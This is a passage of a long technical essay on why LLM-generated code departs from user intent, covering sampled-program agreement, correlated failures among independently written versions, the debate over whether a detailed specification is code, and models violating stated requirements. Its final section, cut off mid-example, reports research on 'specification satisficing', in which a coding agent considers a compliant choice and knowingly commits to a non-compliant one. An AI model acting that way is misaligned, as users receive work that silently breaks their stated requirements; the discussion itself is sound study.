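Limiting the probability of an unseen behaviour to 1% (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 299 matching programs (k = 299). At the same confidence, ten matching programs rule out only alternatives with a probability above 26%, and 25 rule out those above 11%. Generating one program for each of the 378 MBPP tasks cost about $1.30 in total with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so generating 300 programs per task would cost over $391.

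Even smaller increases make a difference, and so does temperature. The table gives the share of tasks on which the programs GPT-4.1-mini wrote from the original descriptions all agreed and were wrong.

| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 samples, temperature 0.8 | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 samples, temperature 0.8 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| 25 samples, temperature 0.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% |
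| 10 samples, temperature 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% |
| 10 samples, temperature 1.0 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

Some of the apparent collapse at five samples is therefore an effect of the small sample size. The rest persists with more samples, and on HumanEval the collapse rate did not change between 10 and 25 samples. Even 300 matching programs would show only that the model very rarely writes anything different, which is no evidence that the programs do what the user wants.

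#### The questions that nobody asks

Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's dialogue, using a second language model with access to the intended program as the user. GPT-4.1-mini sampled programs, generated a question if they differed, sampled again with the answer, and stopped when all the programs matched. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, its pass rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four. With the original task descriptions, its pass rate was 75.8%.

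For 23.0% of the tasks, the first ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour, so the model asked no questions. These tasks make up nearly half of the 48.7% that were still wrong at the end. In the other failures, the model asked at least one question, but the answers did not lead it to the right program. The questions come from differences between the sampled programs, so if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists and miss the larger misunderstanding they share.

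The results were similar for the incomplete MBPP tasks, where the pass rate rose from 32.7% to 51.3%, and better for HumanEval, where it rose from 71.4% to 82.9%. On contradictory MBPP tasks it reached only 13.8%. The study also reports that wrong agreement increased as the dialogue went on. This is partly an effect of the procedure, because a dialogue ends only when the programs agree, so every remaining failure counts as a collapse. The 23.0% that received no question is the fairer measure of the blind spot. A model could also ask without waiting for its programs to disagree, and benchmarks of question asking test whether models do.

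### Misreading or inability?

A model may also write the same wrong program ten times because the problem is too hard for it. It may use the same method each time, even though that method is too slow or does not cover every case. LiveCodeBench fits this explanation. Removing information from its descriptions left the rate of wrong agreement between 0.92 and 1.00 times the original, so the missing information is very unlikely to have been the cause. Richter and Papadakis's measure does not separate misreading from lack of ability, because it counts every task on which all the programs agree and fail, whether or not the description is complete. Their 18% to 32% for the original LiveCodeBench problems is better read as a rate of consistent failure than as a rate of misreading.

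The evidence for misreading is stronger on MBPP and HumanEval. GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed on a wrong program roughly two, three or more times as often when the description changed but the task stayed the same. The difficulty of the tasks cannot explain this increase, because the model often solved them with the original description.

But some of the benchmarks' intents are odd. Most people would say that the largest of 3, 7.5 and 5 is 7.5, and the model's reading of MBPP/294 seems more natural than the one in the tests. The contradictory descriptions by Larbi and colleagues add to the problem, since the tests still check for the original requirement. Valentin and colleagues' figures suggest that such mismatches are common in MBPP. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 4 Opus, the error fell from 16.4% to 6.3% on HumanEval but only from 30.4% to 27.2% on MBPP, probably because many of the remaining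 MBPP "errors" concern behaviour that the descriptions do not determine.

These objections affect the remedy more than the warning. A model that lacks the ability needs a better method, and asking the user a question would not help. When the intent is odd, only the user can supply it, so a question would be more valuable, but the model has no reason to ask because its samples agree. Whatever the cause, a user who relied on agreement would have accepted the wrong program.

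### Voting and independently written programs

Many systems use clusters to choose an answer rather than to find doubtful tasks. They run all the samples and return a program from the largest cluster. In the 7-to-3 example, this would select one of the seven. Voting works well when correct programs give the same outputs and wrong ones fail in different ways.

Suppose three programs each fail on 10% of inputs. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of inputs, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote still fails on 10% and the extra programs don't help. Samples from one model may well fail on the same inputs, so it seems sensible to use programs from different sources.

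Engineers of safety-critical systems had the same idea decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the finished system uses the output that most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

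Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student missed one of the two ways they can. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. Some parts of a problem lead many people to the same wrong solution. Language models could agree on a wrong program for the same reason, even if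 every description were perfect.

#### The experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. It used 69 configurations, combining five agent programs, 23 models (including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

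Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains them. A program with this mistake would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

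Changing the programming language did not remove the mistake. There were 419 shared failures among the Python versions, and the same number among the Rust versions and among the Pascal versions. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that seems too generous to the agents, because the question about the circle has only one right answer. Ambiguity better explains a smaller group of failures, in which programs compared angles in two ways whose results differ because numerical precision is limited.

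Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one poor version, which failed 10,469 times by itself. Voting did not help groups in which two members shared the circle mistake, and the worst group failed on 419 tests. Overall, 56% of single versions and 68% of groups had no failures.

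#### How much different models help

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test of voting, with twelve models, five programming languages and 224 medium-difficulty programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made hardly any difference.

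No combination of models did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS-120B alone was fully correct in 98% of cases, and its strongest pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. Nogueira and colleagues advise teams to test the best available model alone before paying for several. They did not include the largest models of the time, so the exact rates may not apply to those models.

They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of calculating from a grid's overall dimensions and ignoring how its values were arranged. Clustering these programs would have shown plenty of disagreement, but a question based on that disagreement could easily have missed the common cause.

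It is unclear whether better models make more independent mistakes. In this study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because they avoided simple errors such as slow algorithms. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. The first study measured shared failures and the second measured identical wrong answers, which are different because two programs can fail the same test with different outputs. Mistakes in the answer key might also explain part of the second result, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

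Similar problems appear outside programming. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often in the minority.

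## Whether a sufficiently detailed specification is already a program

Many of the problems described so far start with something a description leaves open, so an obvious remedy is to write a more detailed one. In specification-first, or spec-driven, development, people write a detailed specification and a coding agent produces the program from it. Gabriella Gonzalez, in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (March 2026), argues that this remedy defeats itself, because a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very much like it.

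The reasoning has four steps:

1. A program determines what happens in every case.
2. A text that determines what happens in every case carries as much information as a program.
3. Writing such a text therefore saves no work.
4. Any shorter text leaves some cases open, and the model decides them.

If all four hold, people can either program under another name or accept the model's guesses.

### Symphony and YAML

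Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that takes tasks from a project board and gives each one to a coding agent. OpenAI published it as a specification, with a version in the language Elixir for reference, and invited people to have an agent build their own. Gonzalez found that much of the document was already close to code. It lists the fields of the program's records with their types, and it gives the startup routine in pseudocode. The rule for retrying a failed task is a formula:

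delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), cap)

The delay is in milliseconds and the default cap is five minutes, so the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then 300 seconds every time after. An English sentence with the same content would be longer and easier to misread.

She then asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, the agent it supervised made no progress on a sample task, creating an empty git repository.

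OpenAI's engineers had better results. In *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report that Codex built the Elixir version in one attempt and also succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. The two accounts involve different agents and languages, and perhaps different drafts of the specification, since OpenAI used the extra builds to find ambiguities and simplify the design. Neither reports a test pass rate, so it is unclear how reliably the specification produces a working program.

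Gonzalez says the document is a sixth as long as the Elixir code. She already considers that long, and compares any further growth to the map in Borges's story that is as large as the empire it depicts. But a sixth would still be a considerable saving in length if the document worked.

Her other case is YAML, a format for configuration files. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a conformance test suite, yet most programs that read YAML do not fully conform to it. So a detailed specification does not guarantee conforming code, even when people write the code. But the case also counts against her title. If the YAML specification were code, anyone could run it, and nobody would have needed to write the nonconforming programs.

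### Dijkstra's objection

Gonzalez draws on *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, an essay from the late 1970s by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Dijkstra argued that changing the interface between people and machines can increase the work on both sides, because both also have to communicate across it. People who wanted to instruct computers in ordinary language had assumed that the total work was fixed, so they would have less to do if the machine did more. As evidence, Dijkstra argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress depended on the symbols that Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole designed.

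He worried more about error than length. A step in a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, which makes a lot of nonsense easy to exclude. He thought natural language makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". But formality has limits too. The bill-splitting pseudocode was nearly formal and still left the restaurant a cent short.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. Such machines now exist. In *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that they suit the way people have always built software. Almost every program began as a request in natural language, and programmers coped with the ambiguity because they knew the context and could ask questions. Brooker thinks models can now join those conversations, but he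 would still switch to formal notation where exactness matters. One of his examples is Paxos, a method that lets several computers agree on a value. An ambiguity in its English description caused a common bug in implementations.

### Choices that need no words

Hillel Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* responds to a comic strip that makes much the same claim as Gonzalez. Wayne points out that code is only one of the programs a specification allows. His example is a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres, later narrowed to a text box on a website. The request does not specify whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, so 100 miles may come out as 160, 161 or 160.9 kilometres. If the person who asked would be happy with any of these, the specification is sufficient even though it is incomplete.

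A specification is generally sufficient when the user would accept every reasonable program that satisfies it. This is a much weaker requirement than permitting only one program. Sufficiency is hard to confirm. Wayne suggests that the specification was sufficient if the person likes whatever Claude makes, but one good result shows only that one of the permitted programs is acceptable.

How much a specification can leave out depends on how many choices matter to the user and how predictable those choices are. Suppose a program involves 100 independent choices, each with two equally likely options. Specifying all of them takes 100 bits of information. If the user cares about only 20, 20 bits are enough. Now suppose the model has a 99% chance of picking the right option for ten of those 20, which follow common practice, and a 90% chance for each of the other ten. If the user states nothing,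 the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or 32%. Stating only the ten less predictable choices raises it to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, provided the model follows those instructions.

Many advocates regard a specification as a list of decisions, not a replacement for code. A freeCodeCamp guide to the method points out that an agent will make every decision the specification omits, so people write one to make the important decisions first. Syme (2025) goes further in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, arguing that ambiguity is often useful generality and that the skill is often in specifying less. The course slides *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity* propose that the agent bring up the open choices and that people approve those that affect anyone who calls the code.

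Shared conventions carry a lot of information, but not all of it. One common misunderstanding listed in the slides is that an algorithm's name and a type signature are enough to define a module. Their example is the token bucket, which limits how often clients can use a service by giving each one a balance that drops with each request and refills over time. A programmer who reads "token bucket" knows most of the design, but the name does not determine whether a new client starts with a full or empty balance.

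The fourth step of the argument is therefore correct but less damaging than it sounds. A shorter text does leave choices to the model, but many of them are harmless. It is hard to know which ones are harmful, because people tend to leave out the requirements that seem too obvious to mention.

### Equal information, unequal work

The argument that a sufficiently detailed specification is already a program assumes that two texts with the same information take the same effort to write. Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) gives a counterexample in TLA+, a language for describing what a system may do without giving the steps. The example specifies a program that solves the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The program only has to report whether the conjecture is true, so either `return True` or `return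 False` is correct, but nobody knew which when the post appeared. Similarly, a specification for sorting can require the same numbers in ascending order, which determines every output without giving a method.

According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. So Gonzalez has a point about large business systems with many special cases, where the rules themselves make up most of the work, but the argument is much weaker for problems that are easy to state and hard to solve.

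Long before language models wrote code, software engineers disagreed about whether a specification should be something a computer can run. Hayes and Jones argued in 1989 that it should not, because the need to run it can restrict what it expresses and harm the eventual implementation. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, defended executable specifications because they let users see at once how the future software will behave. Both sides assumed that a specification could be something other than a program.

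### An agent rebuilt from 926 words

A short text is sometimes enough. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, a paper subtitled "The Specification Is the Program", had a language model write a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent. It covers the command-line options, the handling of errors and long conversations, and the loop in which the agent calls tools. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, received the specification with the instruction to implement it in a single Python file, and the result worked without manual edits. This new agent then received the same specification and instruction, and wrote another agent. If F(s, a) is the program that agent a produces from specification s, the two steps are:

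agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied the specification. He compares the result with a compiler that can compile itself.

The experiment suggests that a specification need not resemble code to produce a working program, but the 926 words did not contain everything the program needed. Monperrus reports that earlier or smaller models produce programs that are malformed or behave wrongly, so whether the text is sufficient depends on the model. The model has to supply the missing information, and it has probably seen many coding agents in training. A model would be less help with a program unlike any other. Much of the new agent's ability also comes from the language model it calls, since the generated file is only the loop around that model.

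The experiment does not test the requirement gap, because a model wrote the specification and Monperrus checked the programs only against that specification. He describes one build at each step, so the experiment gives no success rate. He leaves open whether the technique works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. His one larger example, StrongDM's Attractor project, has a specification of about 34,900 words, but he gives no measurements of the programs built from it.

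Monperrus nevertheless concludes that teams should keep and review the specification and treat code as disposable. This would be risky for software already in use. He advises writers to treat undescribed behaviour as intentionally undefined, but users come to depend on such behaviour, such as the order of rows in an exported file, and any rebuild could change it. He also recommends keeping the model version fixed, which is sensible but means that the specification alone is not enough to reproduce the program.

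Some of his advice agrees with Gonzalez's complaint. He recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words and describing what the program does, not how it does it. He considers a sentence that names a data structure or a library probably too low-level, and much of Symphony's document would fail that test. He also suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing the results. This reveals an ambiguity only if they resolve it differently.

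### What a compiler guarantees

The security company Trail of Bits argued in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025) that language models differ from compilers because a compiler preserves the meaning of the source code and a model doesn't guarantee that it will. The company was objecting to a comparison that enthusiasts often make. They argue that hardly anyone reads a compiler's machine code, so in time nobody will need to read generated programs either.

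*Nondeterminism's not the problem* attributes the difference between programs and prompts to the fact that programming languages have a defined meaning and prompts do not. This is a better explanation than determinism, to which Trail of Bits attributes much of the difference. Java's definition is 892 pages long, and if a Java program's behavior contradicts it, the fault is in Java's tools and somebody can fix it. Some departures from a prompt are obvious, but in doubtful cases there is no such document to settle whether the user or the model read the words correctly. People could give prompts a formal meaning, but as the post observes, they would then be writing in a programming language again. They would also need a separate tool to check that the model had respected that meaning. Gonzalez is right to the extent that a machine can enforce precision only in a language that has a definition.

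A compiler guarantees only what the language defines. Code that checks passwords, for example, should take the same time for every input, because an attacker can learn from differences in timing. Most languages offer no way to state this requirement, so programmers long resorted to writing such code in assembly language. Trail of Bits has since extended LLVM, a widely used compiler system, so it can preserve constant timing.

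#### From C to Python

Translation between programming languages is the limiting case for the argument from detail, because the model receives a complete program instead of a description. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this C function into Python:

```
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three wrote a function that returns `n + 1`. The C and Python versions differ for very large numbers. A C `int` typically has 32 bits and a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. C does not define what happens when a program adds one to that, so the program may wrap the result around to a negative number, crash, or do something else. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the translation returns 2,147,483,648.

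The right translation depends on what the C programmer was relying on.

| What the C programmer relied on | A Python expression that preserves it |
|---|---|
| Inputs never reach the limit | `n + 1` |
| This compiler wraps to the lowest number | `(n + 1 + 2**31) % 2**32 - 2**31` |

Trail of Bits's conclusion that the models changed the meaning of the code seems too strong, because C allows any result on overflow, so the Python version still conforms to the source. We can't tell whether it matches the programmer's intent, because the source does not record that intent. The first step of the argument from detail fails here, since even a finished program leaves a case open. A comment such as "n is never above 1,000" would settle that case better than any amount of further code. Comparing the three models' answers would not have revealed the open case, because they agreed.

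#### An unneeded bug fix

Trail of Bits also describes an attempted repair to Vendetect, its tool for finding code copied from one repository to another. When the tool crashed, the developer running it asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust memory in Python, and submitted a detailed change that replaced the repeated calls with a loop. The change stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the unit tests failed.

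The function had been fine, because its inputs were limited so that it never called itself more than a few times. The cause was two files in the developer's repository whose names differed only in capitalization. The Mac's file system treats such names as identical by default, so Git reported an error, which Vendetect passed on with a long trace of its own code.

The code determined what the function did but did not make clear why the design was safe. A specification that recorded the limit on the inputs might have prevented the misdiagnosis. Its absence does not excuse the broken rewrite, since a loop can do the same job as repeated calls and the existing tests already detected the damage. Trail of Bits' broader lesson about models that lack the history of a codebase is plausible, but one incident cannot show how common the problem is.

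### What specification-first development costs

Spec-driven development is new enough that its definition varies. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, which compares three tools for it, finds that the term generally means writing a specification before producing code with AI, then using it to guide both people and the model. Tessl, one of the toolmakers, goes further and treats specifications instead of code as the primary product. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives the usual motive, which is that requirements documents drift out of date until only the code reliably shows what a system does.

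In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) argues that teams should revise the specification as they learn what users want, and have agents update the code to match, rather than write the whole specification first. He is answering a common criticism that spec-driven development is a return to planning everything in advance. His specifications contain the requirements and the main design choices but leave out low-level detail.

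Critics and advocates agree on a good deal. Gonzalez argues that no agent can reliably supply clarity that the writer lacks, and Brooker likewise leaves conflicts between requirements for people to resolve. Wayne expects that programmers will still have to write formal specifications, because attempts to get other people to do it have failed. Gonzalez does not object to pseudocode in a specification, only to calling the result a substitute for code.

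Gonzalez and Brooker disagree about whether specifications save time. Gonzalez says they were never meant to, and that anyone who mainly wants fast delivery is probably better off writing the code directly. She also thinks haste ruins the specification, and describes Symphony's as careless AI-written text. Brooker reports that the largest gains in speed come when agents can work for long periods without supervision, which a specification makes possible, but he gives no figures.

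O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) takes a position in between. A one-line prompt is quick to write, but somebody then has to review the result, explain what was wrong and try again. A full formal specification avoids much of that work but takes a lot of effort at the start. The article expects total effort to be lowest somewhere in the middle, with more detail for predictable work such as data conversion and less for exploratory work. It also counts two easily forgotten tasks, reviewing the specification and deleting the parts that the finished code has made redundant. Old parts need deleting because an agent that finds an old plan beside newer code may try to follow both.

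The few available measurements only modestly support writing a specification first. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes experiments in which models wrote their own specification before the code. On single functions, strong models' pass rate rose from 59% when they wrote code directly to 92% when they wrote a specification first. But it reached 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases without writing a specification, so the extra thinking probably explains most of the gain.

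A harder task was to write a banking service that follows 20 rules, including one that a transfer must never create or destroy money. A weak model passed 23.8% of the checks whether it wrote the code directly or wrote a specification and the code in one response. It passed 45% when it wrote the specification first and implemented it in a separate step. With four runs, this improvement could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18), or it could come from the second pass at the problem that the separate step gave the model. A strong model gained only about two percentage points from the specification.

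These experiments don't answer Gonzalez's question about effort, because the models wrote the specifications and no person spent time deciding what the software should do. In the same article, five reviewers took an average of 48 minutes to check code against an approved specification and 27 minutes to check it without one, and found about as many faults either way. A specification may still save time overall when people use it repeatedly, as OpenAI did by building Symphony in six languages. To find out, someone would have to count the hours spent writing the specification, reviewing it, correcting the code and making later changes, and compare the total with the hours needed to write the same software directly.

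## Why code departs from requirements that were written down

Models often don't follow what a specification states, although people in the debate over detailed specifications assume they will. A program can violate a requirement that is stated clearly in the prompt and easy to satisfy on its own. This is different from guessing wrongly about a requirement that nobody stated.

### Forty requirements

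Suppose a specification has n requirements and a program meets requirement i with probability pᵢ. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it meets all of them is a product:

P(all met) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model has a 99% chance of meeting each of 40 requirements, independently of the others, it has a 67% chance of meeting them all. At 95% each, that chance falls to 13%. A model can therefore look dependable to someone who checks one requirement at a time and still miss at least one requirement in most long specifications.

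*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed six coding-style rules, one at a time. It always included a licence notice, indented as instructed and wrote a docstring. It followed a rule about comparisons 99.2% of the time, one about line length 86.8% and one about the length of variable names 79.4%. If its success on each rule were independent of the others, it would follow all six 68% of the time.

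Without the assumption of independence, the individual rates determine only a range:

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all met) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The lower limit applies if no two requirements ever fail together, and the upper limit if the requirement that fails most often also fails whenever any other does. For the six style rules, the range is 65% to 79%. For 40 requirements, it is 60% to 99% if each is met 99% of the time, and 0% to 95% if each is met 95% of the time.

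Failures to meet different requirements are probably not independent, because they often share a cause. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build a web service and ran 291 checks on each result. Under the strictest requirements, GPT-5.2 passed an average of 48% of the checks, yet 3 of its 12 runs passed all of them. If the checks were independent, almost no run would have done so. A service with a broken login fails every check that needs a logged-in user, but a run without such a fault may pass every check. Shared causes make the chance of meeting every requirement higher than the product of the chances of meeting each one.

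Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet, which lowers the chance that the code meets them all. For example, long, descriptive variable names make it harder to stay within a limit on line length. Models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows, so the rate at which they follow a rule on its own may not hold when several rules appear together.

### Following pseudocode

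Following pseudocode is different from passing tests, even though pseudocode should be easy to follow because it lists the steps. A model translating the bill-splitting pseudocode might hand out the leftover cent, as the diners would want, even though this departs from the pseudocode. Another model might replace a sorting loop with a library function, which changes the steps without changing any output.

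*Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 300 Python tasks based on Stack Overflow questions. Each task has a description, pseudocode, a reference program and several tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the pseudocode, and people ran the reference programs and had the faulty ones corrected. Various models then wrote programs for the tasks, and GPT-5 scored each program from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including adherence to the pseudocode.

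Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.29 for adherence when it wrote the code directly, and 4.80 in a pipeline where it wrote pseudocode, then the program, then tests for it. Two people rated 100 tasks, 50 each, and their adherence ratings averaged 4.83. The programs passed 84.6% of the tests overall but only 71% on the hard tasks, where adherence was still 4.70.

The adherence score is probably not a separate measurement, so these figures are weak evidence that programs can follow pseudocode closely and still fail. For every model, the score is within 0.06 of the correctness score, and two of the small models received the same average on all six qualities. GPT-5 seems to have given each program a general grade. The pipeline also added tests, so its improvement can't be attributed to pseudocode alone. Giving the model only the pseudocode would come closer to measuring fidelity. The benchmark allows this,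 but the paper reports no results for it.

In *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models translate solutions to 323 LeetCode problems between six programming languages. The models translated either directly or using pseudocode they wrote themselves as an intermediate step. Translating the solutions in each language into each of the other five languages made 9,690 tasks.

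In one task, a C++ program counts the binary digits of a number n and returns the largest number with that many binary digits. It calculates the count as `log2(n) + 1`, rounded down. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's direct translation into Rust rounded the logarithm up instead. Both methods give three digits for n = 5. But for n = 4, the logarithm is exactly 2, so the C++ program counts three digits and returns 7, while the Rust program counts two and returns 3. All five models failed in a similar way, but four succeeded after writing pseudocode.

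The successful pseudocode calls for the number of bits needed to represent n and never mentions a logarithm. It helped because it stated the purpose of the step and left out the method. The example therefore shows a benefit of abandoning the original steps, which is nearly the opposite of following them faithfully.

Chen and colleagues recommend producing both translations and choosing between them by comparing their outputs with those of the original program. This improved accuracy over direct translation by 4.1% on easy problems, 7.4% on medium ones and 13.8% on hard ones. When the models worked from better pseudocode, pass rates were 96% to 98% on easy problems but only 67% to 83% on hard ones. Some of the remaining failures probably occurred because the models didn't follow the steps correctly, but the tests check only outputs, so they cannot distinguish these failures from errors in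 the pseudocode.

In *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, Kanagawa (2026) checked every step as six chat assistants carried out a 1987 algorithm for tuning an industrial controller. The algorithm looks up measurements in tables, follows branches in a fixed order and stops at the first confident result. The assistants received the full specification and had to work through four cases without writing code. They failed a case if they got a single intermediate value wrong or took a wrong branch.

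Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four cases. Gemini's reasoning mode, Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode and the free version of ChatGPT passed three each, Copilot's "Smart" mode passed two, and Gemini Flash passed none. One assistant put 23.97% in the table row for 25–30%. It also continued after it should have stopped because it interpreted the answer format as requiring another entry. Gemini Flash cited a table entry that did not exist.

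This is the most direct of the three measurements of fidelity, but it does not measure code generation. When a model writes a program instead, the computer does the lookups, so the model only has to copy the tables correctly once. One model's perfect score is hard to reconcile with Kanagawa's hypothesis that language models lack the capacity to follow a deterministic specification, but four cases are too few to show that the model is reliable. A model with a 75% chance of passing each case would pass all four about 32% of the time.

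We therefore still do not know how often models depart from clear pseudocode when they write programs. An experiment could measure this by giving models only the pseudocode, with steps unusual enough that the standard program for the task would produce different outputs. It could then compare each generated program's outputs with those from executing the pseudocode directly.

### When structural requirements accumulate

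Dente and colleagues used a web-service experiment to test what happens as requirements about a program's structure accumulate. The service has 19 operations for handling articles, comments and users, and its required behaviour stayed the same throughout. The prompt always named a web framework, and could also require a layered architecture, a particular database, and an ORM, which is a library that lets code treat database rows as objects. Agents started from an empty repository and had three attempts at each task.

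The table shows the average share of checks that five combinations of model and agent program passed. Runs that violated a structural requirement scored zero.

| Model and agent program | Framework only | One more requirement | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
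| GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini in OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |

The eight combinations that began above 50% fell by an average of 30 points from the first condition to the last. Dente and colleagues call this constraint decay.

The agents mostly followed the structural requirements, although the name suggests that they lose track of them. Only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed runs in mini-SWE-agent were classed as violations of a structural requirement, and ignoring such violations in the scoring reduced the average drop by only two points. In about 71% of the failed runs, the service started but behaved wrongly, for example by returning the wrong rows from the database. Adding structural requirements mainly made the agents violate the behavioural requirements they already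 had.

Much of the decay probably occurs because a service with a real database is harder to write than one whose storage method is left to the agent. The number of requirements does not explain it well, because some requirements had much larger effects than others. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the pass rate by 19 points, SQLite by 14 and the layered architecture by 9, but requiring an ORM in addition to a database lowered it by only about one point, which is within the margin of error.

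The pass rate also depended on the framework. Averaged over three models and both agent programs, it was 51% with Express, which leaves most things explicit, and 24% with FastAPI, which relies more on conventions. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors when run in mini-SWE-agent came from one default setting in the Fastify framework that rejects certain requests if their body is empty.

Dente and colleagues propose giving agents framework documentation or having them plan around the constraints, but they tested neither. Their results suggest that someone with no reason to prefer a particular framework should choose one with few hidden conventions.

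### Specification satisficing

In some failures, the agent thinks of a way to meet the requirement and then chooses something else. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The agent considers a choice that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
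2. It commits to another choice that does not.
3. It accepts that second choice because of premises that do not follow from the description.

Their worked example uses cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to add a feature that converts as many fields as it can and records the ones that fail. A `refine` method then takes new data and must fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted. If field a has converted, b and c have failed, and the new data contains values for a and b, the method should repair b and leave a unchanged.

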